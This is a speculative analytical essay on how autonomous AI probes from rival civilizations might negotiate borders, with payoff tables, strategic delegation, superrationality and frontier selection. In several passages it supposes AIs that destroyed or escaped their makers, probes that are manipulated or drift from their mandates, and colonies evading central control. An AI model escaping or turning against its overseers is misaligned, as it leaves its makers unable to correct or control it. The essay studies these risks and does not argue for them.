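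*On Protocols for Activities Following Discovery of an ETI Probe* expects each side to plan for the other's deceptions, knowing that the other has done the same. The essay argues that humanity should be willing to lie until it has established a visitor's good faith beyond doubt, but accepts that honesty may turn out to be the better policy. Lying has a particular drawback for a probe that wants a treaty, because a rival that catches one probe lying has reason to distrust every probe with the same design.

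Hein and Baxter think a probe would probably meet an AI more capable than itself and could not prove that AI safe. They argue from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about when a system can trust its own proofs, that a program can prove an alien program safe only if it is at least as powerful as the alien one. This claim seems too strong. No method can decide the safety of every possible program, but a weak program can still prove useful facts about some stronger ones. It can also check a proof that it could never have found, so the stronger AI could supply one. The probe would still have to confirm that the other AI was running the program it had shown.

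A probe and an alien intelligence would almost certainly have different goals, but that doesn't mean their meeting must be competitive. Different goals can make trade easier, as when one side wants metal and the other wants starlight.

The probe's goals may change too. Michaud (2013), in *The Ethics of Unintended Consequences*, asks how independent a probe's intelligence should be, since radiation could damage it on a long journey, or it could connect information in ways its makers never expected. Copying errors also build up over generations of probes, and an error in the mandate could turn permission for a ten-year truce into permission for a permanent treaty.

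Probes could catch most such errors by comparing their mandates. If three copies each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an error in the same clause, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a million. But comparison wouldn't detect a change in interpretation. Two probes could carry identical orders to make peace with any rival that was "not hostile" and still disagree about what counts as hostile.

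Even probes that work perfectly can make conflicting promises. Suppose one of A's probes promises B to keep all armed craft out of a star cluster. Fifty light-years away, another of A's probes promises to help C defend a base in that cluster. Neither probe learns of the other's promise for 50 years, and A then has to break one of the promises. Closer to the midpoint between two homes, where probes meet the rival without news of one another, thousands of treaties could conflict. A can prevent this by letting each probe make promises only about the systems that it and its copies control, but A then loses the benefits of the fifth and sixth mandates.

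Identical probes also share their flaws. A rival that captures one can run copies of it and try different arguments, offers and threats until it finds one that works on every probe. If only one approach in a million makes the probe concede too much, a rival that tries ten million different approaches has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one that works.

Limiting what a probe can concede in any conversation may be a better safeguard than varying the probes' designs. If a probe can grant at most a ten-year truce in one system, even a perfect manipulator can get only that, although the manipulator could return ten years later for another.

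### An envoy who cannot concede

Limits on a probe's authority can also improve its bargaining position. Schelling noted that a negotiator gains power from instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, provided the other side can see them. He also pointed out that an agent may have a stronger reason than its employer to stand firm. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. A probe's AI that expects to meet the same rival at many stars may have a similar reason to stand firm.

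Economists call this *strategic delegation*. Someone hands a decision to an agent whose instructions or incentives differ from their own, because this changes how others behave. In the dispute over 100 systems, suppose B makes a single offer and A's probe accepts or refuses it. A refusal means war, which gives each side an expected 30. The table shows what A gets if its probe has orders to refuse anything below a certain minimum:

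| Minimum share A's probe may accept | B can read the mandate | B can't read it and offers an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 30 | Just over 30 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 65 | 65 | 30, from war |

If B can read the mandate, it offers only the minimum the probe is allowed to accept, so A does better with a tough mandate than a flexible one. If B can't read the mandate, its offer can't depend on what the mandate requires. Setting a high minimum then gains A's home nothing, and it causes a war if the minimum is above B's offer. Announcing that the probe must have 65 wouldn't convince B, because a probe with a lower minimum would say the same.

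If B has a probability *v* of reading the mandate correctly, a minimum of 65 gives A an average of 65*v* + 30(1 − *v*), which is more than 50 only if *v* is above 57%. A minimum of 50 gives A 50 whether or not B reads the mandate correctly, so it suits a home that doesn't know how well its rivals can inspect its probes. It also avoids a clash with a rival that has chosen the same minimum, whereas two homes that both demand 65 return to a commitment race.

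Home could broadcast the mandate at launch, but B wouldn't know whether home had changed it since. B could also inspect the probe's code, but a forgery could be hard to detect. This difficulty matters most for mandates that demand a lot, because A has an obvious reason to fake such a mandate.

The home civilization can set a firm limit on what a probe may give up and still leave it free to devise an agreement. Leinster's captains could have had strict orders never to reveal the way home and still have thought of exchanging ships. The home civilization would have to state the limit in terms of what it values, since a minimum of 50 systems could rule out a trade in which the probe takes 40 systems and gets most of the metal.

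### Rules that humans have written for first contact

Humanity's best-known rules for first contact are close to the second mandate. The latest version is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026). It asks scientists who confirm a discovery to promptly tell the public and the UN Secretary-General, and not to reply while the United Nations and other representative bodies consider whether to respond and what to say.

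The Academy adopted its first declaration in 1989 and a shorter update in 2010. A group began the latest revision in 2022, and the clause about replies changed several times. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 draft was stricter than the 2010 text and that an August 2025 draft offered milder wording for discussion. By September 2025 the text included the ban on replying during consultations.

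The new wording is slightly stricter than the version the Academy sent to a UN committee in 2000. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) quotes the earlier version as ruling out a reply "until appropriate international consultations have taken place". The 2026 declaration rules one out until the consultations have produced an outcome. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced that more than 350 researchers and practitioners had been involved in the update. Garrett and colleagues report that more than 350 people were invited to comment on the August 2025 draft, and 30 responded.

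The declaration leaves the procedure for these consultations to a separate agreement. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) observes that the world has no political institutions able to make such a decision for all of humanity. The rules are also voluntary. Michaud noted that any public or private institution could ignore the original declaration.

A ban on replying before consultation does little harm if a signal comes from 1,000 light-years away, because five years of consultation would add only 0.25% to the 2,000 years that a message and its answer take. The same ban would be dangerous for a probe a few light-hours from a rival that doubles its machines every ten years. The rival might take silence for hostility, and the home civilization could not finish consulting in time to affect the outcome.

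Gertz proposes a treaty with 16 articles to govern humanity's dealings with aliens or their machines. Universe Today's *Is Anyone Planning for Diplomacy with an Extraterrestrial Civilization?* reports that the treaty would be based on peaceful relations and openness between nations. A UN committee would vet every message and the General Assembly would approve it, according to The Daily Beast's *We Need a Diplomatic Game Plan for When We Meet E.T.* The UN could cut off communication with aliens that seemed hostile, and a friendly alien probe would have the legal rights of a human ambassador.

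Two civilizations at a border could adopt a similar rule and promise not to capture, copy or take apart each other's envoys. This would reduce the danger that a rival learns to manipulate all of a civilization's probes by studying one. But the rival could secretly break the promise, and would have the most reason to do so when it was planning to break its other agreements too. Ken Wisian, a geophysicist who studies first contact, told The Daily Beast he was sceptical that countries would agree to Gertz's own treaty.

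Hein and Baxter suggest that the public debate and agree on a policy before launch to guide the probe's AI in weighing the benefits of contact against the risks of exposure. Such a policy wouldn't depend on later instructions, but the home civilization would have to keep it stable for a very long time. Michaud warns that interstellar dialogue needs a continuity of purpose that human societies rarely achieve.

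### Whether AIs can be left to prevent conflict

Home might prefer to give its probes broad authority and trust them to find a peaceful solution, especially if they are far more intelligent than their makers. Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that this isn't safe. The paper is about AI systems built by different developers on Earth, but one of its examples is two AIs bargaining over the resources of space.

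Torges first argues that conflict doesn't require bad intentions. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments would both have regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they came close to starting one. Two AIs that faithfully served their makers could do the same. He gives two reasons for thinking that greater intelligence wouldn't be enough to prevent this.

Several agreements may be better than war for both sides, and each side may prefer a different one. In the dispute over metal and starlight, for example, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules select different agreements. Both rules are reasonable, and a more intelligent AI could not discover a fact that makes one of them correct.

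Two AIs may also start with different beliefs about what they can't observe. Suppose A threatens to fight unless B gives up a star system. A expects B to believe the threat, but B thinks most such threats are bluffs and refuses. They go to war, even though A made the threat only because it expected B to give in. Each belief may have been reasonable given what that side knew.

The AIs could try to agree on a method for choosing between their rules. But each method would favour one side, so they would have to bargain over the method too, which Torges describes as "incompatibility problems all the way down". The AIs' training, or an early commitment, may also have fixed their preferences so firmly that they can't compromise.

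#### Evidence from people and machines

Some of Torges's evidence comes from the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. He cites a 2005 study by Henrich and colleagues, who found that average offers by Western university students usually ranged from 42% to 48%, while the averages across 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. People who grow up in different places can therefore learn different ideas of what offer is acceptable. Torges also cites a review that found less cooperation between people from different cultures than within one culture. He considers this weak evidence because the players may have distrusted strangers.

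Torges cites 2021 work by Stastny and colleagues in which AI systems trained by the same procedure could end up with incompatible rules because of random differences at the start. Two civilizations' AIs would have much less in common than those systems did.

The recent tests had language models read an opponent's code or reason about safe Pareto improvements. A negotiating probe would need these skills, but the tests didn't cover a whole crisis at a border. An AI built for interstellar travel could also be far better than those models. But if Torges is right, better reasoning won't be enough unless the two sides' rules are compatible.

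#### Replies to the argument

Torges argues that an AI's makers would probably not build it to accept any offer, because a system known to do so is easy to exploit. This answers the objection that a rational AI would accept almost any offer if the alternative were a terrible war. In the table of mandates, for example, a probe gets just over 30 systems when B knows it will accept that few.

The AIs might also fight a limited war and then return to talks. This could work at a border where both sides have hidden reserves. Torges points out that it fails if the first exchange is too destructive or if commitments prevent either side from changing its demand.

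More hopefully, advanced AIs might recognize the problem and reason together about what rule would be fair. Torges accepts that this may happen but sees no guarantee that AI development will produce systems that think this way. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore favours designing powerful AI systems to be more cooperative from the start.

Torges thinks developers are better placed than their AIs to solve the problem because they can't predict as easily which bargaining rule will favour them. This gives them less reason to argue about the rule, but they can still see that they would all benefit from avoiding war. They could agree to build compatible systems or a single joint one, though he doesn't think either is certain.

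Two civilizations that have never met can't make such an agreement. Like the developers, though, neither home civilization knows whether it will be the stronger side or which side will arrive first. Each may therefore find an even-handed rule easier to accept before launch than its probe would after learning how many machines the rival has. But neither can ensure that the other chooses the same rule.

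If the homes choose different rules, only the probes can resolve the mismatch. In the dispute over metal and starlight, the Nash rule gives A 5 points and B 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each 6.7. The probes could toss a fair coin to choose between the rules. A would then average 5.8 points and B 8.3, whereas both would get nothing if they fought. The probes would still have to agree on the odds, but an even toss is an obvious choice that treats both rules alike. If A's probe had orders to refuse anything below 6.7, it could not accept the toss, because it might end up with 5.

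## Five default policies tested on the same encounters

A default policy needs more than an order to refuse any deal worth less than 6.7 points. It also has to cover rivals that won't bargain, rivals that are far stronger, and rivals whose conduct at home is appalling. Suppose a home can choose among five complete policies.

A probe that *takes everything* attacks every system it has a chance of winning, including those the rival already holds. A probe that *holds the line* fortifies the systems its side reached first and never crosses the first-arrival line. One that *leaves a gap* does the same but stops ten systems short of that line. One that *shares* holds the line while it offers to trade, settle systems jointly or merge, and opens ten of its systems to the rival to start talks. One that *withdraws* retreats to territory its side has already developed as soon as it detects a rival.

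Each policy then meets the same five rivals:

- an equal that follows the same policy as the probe
- an equal *opportunist*, which takes whatever is undefended but leaves fortified systems alone
- an older civilization that reached 80 of the 100 disputed systems first and would win a war 80% of the time
- an AI of equal strength whose makers are dead or tried to stop it
- an equal that leaves fortified systems alone but enslaves and kills other beings in its own territory

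The outcomes below are original analysis based on the earlier 100-system examples, not findings from the literature. A war uses up resources worth 20 systems on each side, so equals expect 30 each. In a war against the older civilization, the probe's side expects nothing and the older side expects 60. When two sides trade, one wants metal and the other wants starlight, so an equal split is worth 75 systems to each side instead of 50. Rivals fill whatever the probe leaves empty, unless they follow the same policy as the probe. Each cell lists the outcome for the probe's side first.

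| Policy | Equal with the same policy | Opportunist | Older and stronger | AI without makers | Rival that mistreats others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take everything | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 | 0 / 60 | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 |
| Hold the line | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 20 / 80 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Leave a gap | 40 / 40 | 40 / 60 | 10 / 90 | 40 / 60 | 40 / 60 |
| Share | 75 / 75 | 40 / 60 | 30 / 90 | 75 / 75 if it keeps its word, 40 / 60 if not | 75 / 75 if it agrees to stop, 50 / 50 if not |
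| Withdraw | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

### The cells that decide the comparison

Against an opportunist, a probe that holds the line keeps all 50 of its systems only if it finishes its defences in time. If it has fortified only 30, it ends up with 30. The probe can expand at full speed until it sees the rival's expansion, then fortify. If their homes are a billion light-years apart and both fronts move at 0.8c, it has about 69 million years to do this before the fronts meet. It may not get this warning if the rival hides its expansion.

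Across the five rivals combined, taking everything does worse than holding the line. It does better only against a rival that withdraws, where it gets all 100 systems instead of 50. Against equals that fight back, it gets 30 instead of 50. If all other rivals are equals that fight back, taking everything is the better policy only when more than 29% of rivals withdraw.

The older civilization has no reason to attack a probe that holds the line, because it already has 80 systems and expects only 60 from a war. It would have a reason if the line gave the probe's side more than 40 systems, which could happen if the older civilization were strong but expanded slowly. The probe would then do better to give up everything above 40 than to fight, since it expects no systems from a war.

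If both sides leave a gap, each gives up 10 systems, half of what it would lose in a war. The gap is worthwhile only if it prevents a war that was more than 50% likely. If each side leaves just one system empty, that threshold falls to 5%, but an opportunist will fill a gap of either size.

If the rival keeps its word with probability *p*, sharing gives the probe's side an expected 75*p* + 40(1 − *p*) systems, which is more than 50 if *p* is above 29%. If both sides want the same resources, trade adds nothing, so the probe's side would risk the ten open systems for no gain. An AI without makers could be a good trading partner, because one that wanted only metal would give up starlight for almost nothing, and no home civilization could overrule its promises. But the probe would have no history of kept agreements to judge it by.

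Withdrawing has the worst numbers in the table, but the table leaves out the best argument for it, which is that it might lower the chance of losing everything, for example to vacuum decay. A civilization with 100,000 galaxies of 100 billion stars each has 10¹⁶ systems, so giving up 50 of them is worthwhile if this lowers that chance by more than 5 in 10¹⁵. Retreat could also raise the chance, however, because it gives the rival more systems and a reason to expect another retreat.

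### What ceded territory is worth

The table counts only what each side keeps. A home may also care about what happens in the systems it gives up. Let *u* be the value, by the home's own standards, of a system in the rival's hands, as a fraction of its value in the home's hands. If *u* is 1, the rival uses the system equally well. If *u* is 0, the system is wasted, and if *u* is negative, the rival makes it worse than empty. Against an equal, the total values are:

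- holding the line: 50 + 50*u*
- war: 30 + 30*u*
- withdrawing while the rival takes everything: 100*u*

Withdrawing beats holding the line only if *u* is above 1, meaning the rival would use the systems better than the home would. But if the probe can't hold the line and has to choose between war and retreat, retreat is better if *u* is above 0.43. A home that expects most rivals to use the systems about half as well as it would should therefore prefer losing a cluster to fighting for it.

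People disagree widely about the likely value of *u*. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, so a future that doesn't inherit them in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". In his example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. On this view, *u* is close to 0 for almost any rival. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, accepts that human values are fragile but thinks Yudkowsky overstates the point. He writes that a universe of repetitive happiness might be dull but would be much better than one full of suffering. He adds that his own concern with suffering may influence this judgement.

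A home that cares only about its own descendants will set *u* at 0 whatever the rival does. An impartial home has to compare its descendants with whoever would take their place, and it has little reason to assume that its own descendants are better than average. Before it meets anyone, its best guess of *u* for a typical rival might be not far below 1. It would have to lower that guess for an AI that destroyed its makers, unless the AI had goals or experiences that the home valued.

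The loss also depends on how much the home civilization values additional systems. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls human values "resource-satiable" because people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. If the value of *n* systems is proportional to √*n*, a drop from 50 systems to 40 reduces their value by 11%. For an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, the same drop reduces it by 20%. A civilization with resource-satiable values therefore loses less by leaving a gap and has more reason to avoid gambling on a war.

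#### Whether being first gives a moral claim

A home might think that whoever reaches a system first has a right to it, however well the other side would use it. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that people come to own land by working it, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Under Locke's rule, a probe that has just landed has a much weaker claim than a settlement that has mined and built there for a million years. Settlers may also have made plans that depend on keeping what they built.

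The case against this policy is that arriving first is mostly luck. A civilization may owe its head start to a planet that formed a little earlier. In Olson's example at 0.9c, the earlier civilization gets 25 times as much space as the later one, which seems unlikely to leave enough for others. Bostrom lists several other ways to share influence among civilizations, such as one vote for each civilization or one for each joule of energy. He warns against choosing whichever seems fairest to us and insisting on it.

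The first-arrival line can serve as a border even if it gives nobody a moral claim. But a home that treats it as a moral claim has to honour it even when the rival was first and would use the systems badly. The home also has to decide whether an AI without makers can own anything. If machines can't hold territory in their own right, the AI's 50 systems are open to anyone. The AI could then treat the probe's systems as open too, since the probe's makers may have died out after it left.

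#### A rival that mistreats others

Oesterheld imagines a distant civilization of billions of happy, law-abiding, art-producing beings who enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent ones every year. He suspects many people who care about such distant beings would judge it harshly. For a home that shares this judgement, *u* is negative. If each system in the rival's hands does *h* times as much harm as a system in the home's hands does good, holding the line is worth 50 − 50*h* and war is worth 30 − 30*h*, so war is the better policy if *h* is above 1.

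This is the strongest argument for fighting in any of the five encounters, but a border war would do little for the victims. It could stop the mistreatment from spreading to the disputed systems, but most victims would live deep in developed territory that an attacker couldn't take. Some victims would probably die in the fighting. The probe's report could also be wrong, or the rival could have staged the mistreatment.

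Trade might do more to stop the mistreatment. In the table, trade is worth 25 systems to the rival, so the probe could offer it only if the mistreatment ends. The rival should agree if the practice is worth less than 25 systems to it and inspectors can check that it has stopped. If the rival refuses, the probe can still hold the line. Leaving a gap or withdrawing would be worse, because both give the rival more room for the same practice.

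A policy of attacking abusive neighbours would also expose the home civilization to attack. Oesterheld notes that many civilizations might disapprove of humanity if it continued to mistreat animals as it does now. If two civilizations each thought the other's practices were monstrous, both would have a reason to fight, and neither would gain much by showing that it was otherwise peaceful.

### Choosing the policy that both sides should follow

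If a home could be sure that its rival would choose the same policy, only the first column of the table would matter. Sharing would rank first, followed by holding the line, leaving a gap, taking everything and withdrawing. Oesterheld supports this way of thinking with an idea that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called *superrationality*. When two agents reason alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's, even if neither can influence the other.

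In one of Oesterheld's examples, 20 people each receive a letter and must choose whether to cooperate or defect without talking to one another. Anyone who cooperates gives $2 to each of the others, and anyone who defects gets $5. If all cooperate, each receives $38, and if all defect, each receives $5. Defecting earns $5 more whatever the others do. But if one person's decision to cooperate is evidence that raises the chance of each other person cooperating by *r*, someone who cooperates can expect $38*r* more from the others (19 × $2 × *r*). Cooperating is then better if *r* is above about 13%.

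In the earlier game, where two civilizations could raid across their border, restraint requires a closer link between their choices. Raiding gains a side 10 systems whatever its rival does, while the rival's restraint is worth 30, so restraint is better only if *r* is above one third. If only some rivals reason as the home civilization does, and the rest choose independently, those that reason alike must make up more than a third of all rivals, even if they always choose exactly as the home civilization does.

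Oesterheld points out that weak links between agents' decisions can matter when there are enough agents. If one agent's cooperation makes a billion others 1% more likely to cooperate, it can expect ten million more to do so. In the letter game, a person gives up $5 once and may gain from 19 others, but a civilization gives up 10 systems at every border, so the threshold stays at one third however many neighbours it has.

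#### When the argument applies

The link also breaks once an agent knows what the other has chosen. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who predicts people's answers almost perfectly tells a participant that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The participant's own answer is then no longer useful evidence about the others' answers, and defecting looks better. If the postal worker tells everyone, nearly everyone defects, and they all end up worse off than if they had been told nothing.

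A home that writes its default policy before any light from the rival arrives is in a better position than the participant, because neither side knows what the other will choose. The probe at the border, however, may already have seen the rival attack someone. Oesterheld therefore favours *updateless* reasoning, in which an agent follows the rule it would have committed to before it learned such facts. The rule can still include responses to the rival's actions. For example, a home could choose "hold the line, and defend it if attacked" as the policy it wants both sides to follow, so that its probes aren't helpless against an attacker.

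#### Objections to superrationality

Oesterheld stresses that an agent can't infer anything from its own action about others who don't share its reasons for acting. If a home holds back because of superrationality, this is no evidence of how an AI that rejects the idea will act. Many philosophers reject it too. In a survey he cites, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured ignoring such correlations in Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, while about 20% favoured using them.

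The argument also gives little guidance on where the border should be. Oesterheld describes a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each with 100 tons of steel in a separate universe. Each ton that one ruler uses for the other's goal is a ton lost to their own, so they gain nothing by cooperating. Two civilizations that want exactly the same systems are in a similar position. Superrationality gives them a reason to avoid war, but not to prefer one peaceful division over another.

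Each side may also propose a rule for everyone that serves its own interest. In Oesterheld's example, a man called Dennis would like everybody to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", but similar reasoning would lead each of the others to make an exception for themselves. Civilizations meeting at a border might do the same with rules that sound general. The early one might recommend giving territory to whoever arrived first, and the late one might recommend splitting it equally.

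The two civilizations could try to choose as if they didn't know which of them would be early. A civilization that cared only about its average territory would be indifferent between an 80–20 split and a 60–40 split, since both average 50 systems. One whose satisfaction grew with the square root of its territory would prefer 60–40, which gives it about 5% more satisfaction on average. The older civilization in the table could accept this split, because it expects to get the same 60 systems from war. A rule that both sides should follow might therefore differ from the first-arrival line, but its form depends on what each side assumes about the other's values.

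Oesterheld developed the argument to apply to civilizations that can never meet. He thinks it has few implications for dealings between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. Two probes at the same star may also have such evidence. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of later work, the subject isn't one of the Center's current research priorities.

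Holding the line doesn't depend on superrationality. It does well against itself, and it gets 50 systems against an opportunist that reasons quite differently. Sharing depends more on superrationality, because it does well only when the rival is also willing to share.

### Norms that older civilizations may share

Bostrom suggests that a new civilization should look for rules that others already follow. He uses the term *cosmic host* for whatever beings have the most influence over everything that exists, including any other universes. They might be ancient civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists and may have norms, much as countries have the Geneva Conventions. He therefore argues that humanity should build superintelligent AI that respects those norms and becomes a "good cosmic citizen".

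Such norms could arise if advanced societies come to want similar things as they develop, if neighbours settle on rules through long contact, or if civilizations that never meet predict one another's choices and adjust their own. Bostrom concedes that members of the host could also be in conflict or have nothing to do with each other.

He offers both practical and moral reasons to comply. The host might treat newcomers according to how they behave. Apart from that threat, newcomers may have a moral reason to comply, just as a passenger in a sleeping compartment may have a moral reason to leave the window open when all the others want it open, even if he is strong enough to force it shut. And if there are moral truths to discover, beings who know far more than we do about everything else may also know more about morality.

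For a probe, this would mean cooperating widely, helping to end other civilizations' wars when it could do so without making them worse, and using only part of its resources for its own purposes. This advice is consistent with holding the line or sharing, but not with taking everything. Against the older civilization in the table, it might also mean accepting fewer than 20 systems if an established norm required it. Bostrom also suggests that a "hard maximizing mindset" could be wrong in itself and that "game theory may be morally suspect", which would be a reason not to choose a policy from a table like the one above.

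Nobody knows what the norms are, however, and Bostrom accepts that we often can't tell what they require. An opportunistic rival could exploit this by announcing that all older civilizations expect newcomers to give up disputed systems. A deferential probe that believed this would do no better than one that withdraws. The probe should look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as old light showing that the rival has followed the same rule at its other borders for millions of years.

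The rival at the border may not belong to the host either. Much of Bostrom's case rests on simulations and on places too distant to reach. He thinks it is far from certain, and arguably not likely, that even the observable universe contains another civilization. His argument gives no particular reason to think the first rival a probe meets knows the host's norms any better than the probe does.

The norms could also be bad by the home's standards. Bostrom considers the possibility that most members of the host are AIs whose makers lost control of them, and that nearly all of these AIs ended up with the same goal. They might then prefer new civilizations to lose control of their AIs too, and a home that deferred to them would help repeat that disaster. An older civilization's power and knowledge may be reasons to listen to it, but they don't show that the home should obey its rules. Bostrom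 presents the paper as a draft that doesn't weigh every relevant consideration. Its most practical advice, to be modest and cooperative towards strangers, would still apply if no host existed.

### Whether restraint can survive at the front

Even if a home civilization chooses the right policy, the probes at its border may stop following it. Hanson (1998) argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that selection will eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave, because colonies want different things and the ones that spread fastest will be at the edge.

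In his model, a ship called a seed lands at a star and grows into a colony, which then launches more seeds. Suppose one seed in 1,000 survives the trip. A colony that waits until it has 2,000 seeds can expect to found two new colonies. A neighbour that launches at 1,000 can expect to found only one, but does so sooner, and its descendants pull further ahead with every generation. Colonies at the edge therefore launch as early as they can without dying out, so that on average exactly one seed from each colony survives to found another.

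Colonies that stay to build something lasting fall behind. If they keep their ancestors' goals, they will hurry to catch up and abandon any resources that take too long to exploit. Hanson compares the result to a "wildfire" that burns the easy fuel and leaves the thick trunks. Under a policy of fortifying each system on arrival, a probe would lose this race.

The model applies only if colonies' goals vary or change, the colonies are free to act on them, and selection has enough time to work. It also assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty system, so the first to land gets it. Hanson ignores differences in the resources needed to defend a system, and he leaves property rights and coordination between colonies for later work. Hanson (2008) later writes that behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

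#### Speed and aggression are different traits

Selection for speed doesn't automatically produce aggression towards rivals. Until the fronts meet, a probe that will only defend its border can expand in the same way as one that will try to take all of its rival's territory. The instruction adds almost no weight to a probe, and a probe that waits for a warning before it fortifies loses no time. Selection would therefore favour neither rule for hundreds of millions of years.

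A slower type still has a good chance of keeping up for long enough. Over 500 million light-years, a type that is 1% slower falls behind by 5 million, which is less than the average distance between galaxies. Selection also works over generations, and Sandberg notes that long jumps allow few of them. Hanson's model uses short hops instead.

Copying errors are a separate danger, because selection wouldn't remove a faulty rule about rivals before probes met any. The next table gives the chance that a probe still carries the original rule at two error rates. The rate is one per 1,000 copies without correction and three per million when probes compare three copies to correct errors.

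| Route | Generations | One error per 1,000 copies | Three errors per million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million light-years in the longest hops | 9 | 99.1% | 99.997% |
| 500 million light-years, stopping at every galaxy | 63 | 94% | 99.98% |
| Across one galaxy in hops of 10 light-years | 10,000 | 0.005% | 97% |

Suppose first contacts happen in 4,000 galaxies and each lineage has stopped at every galaxy on the way. Probes would arrive with an altered rule in about 240 of those galaxies without correction, and in fewer than one with it. Spreading from star to star within each galaxy would add many more errors, so the probes would need to keep comparing copies there too.

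Error correction can't stop a colony that changes its rules on purpose. In the Overcoming Bias post on cosmic conflict, Hanson argues that distant colonies would be very hard for a central government to control, and that a single escaped group could undo a ban on expansion. He thinks authorities might therefore be tempted to ban interstellar colonization beyond some manageable limit, which would put their civilization at a great disadvantage if it met a grabby one. A ban on crossing a border is less fragile, because the rival's fortified systems keep a rebel colony from outrunning the rest of its civilization into empty space. The colony may still start a local war if it attacks.

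#### Selection after the fronts meet

Once there is a border, selection can act on how probes treat rivals. Probes that withdraw lose their systems, those that leave a gap lose some, and those that hold a fortified line keep theirs. An attacker expects 30 systems from fighting probes that hold a line and 50 from leaving them alone, so attacking doesn't spread. If defence is weak enough that striking first gives an attacker more than a 70% chance of winning, it expects more than 50 systems, and selection favours attack.

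Hanson's argument also affects which rivals a probe should expect to meet. Colonists whose ancestors survived by staying at the leading edge may care about little else. A border blocks their advance, so they would have a strong motive to look for undefended systems on the other side. If many fronts are like this, opportunists will be common, and a policy that relies on restraint without defenses will fail more often than the table's five equally detailed columns might suggest.

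Sandberg argues that a civilization can't enforce coordination over large distances, so it has to set good ground rules before its parts lose contact. Safeguards that keep those rules unchanged would also preserve any mistake in them. If the first probes carried a rule that gave a much stronger rival a reason to attack, faithful copying would spread that rule to every galaxy on the border.
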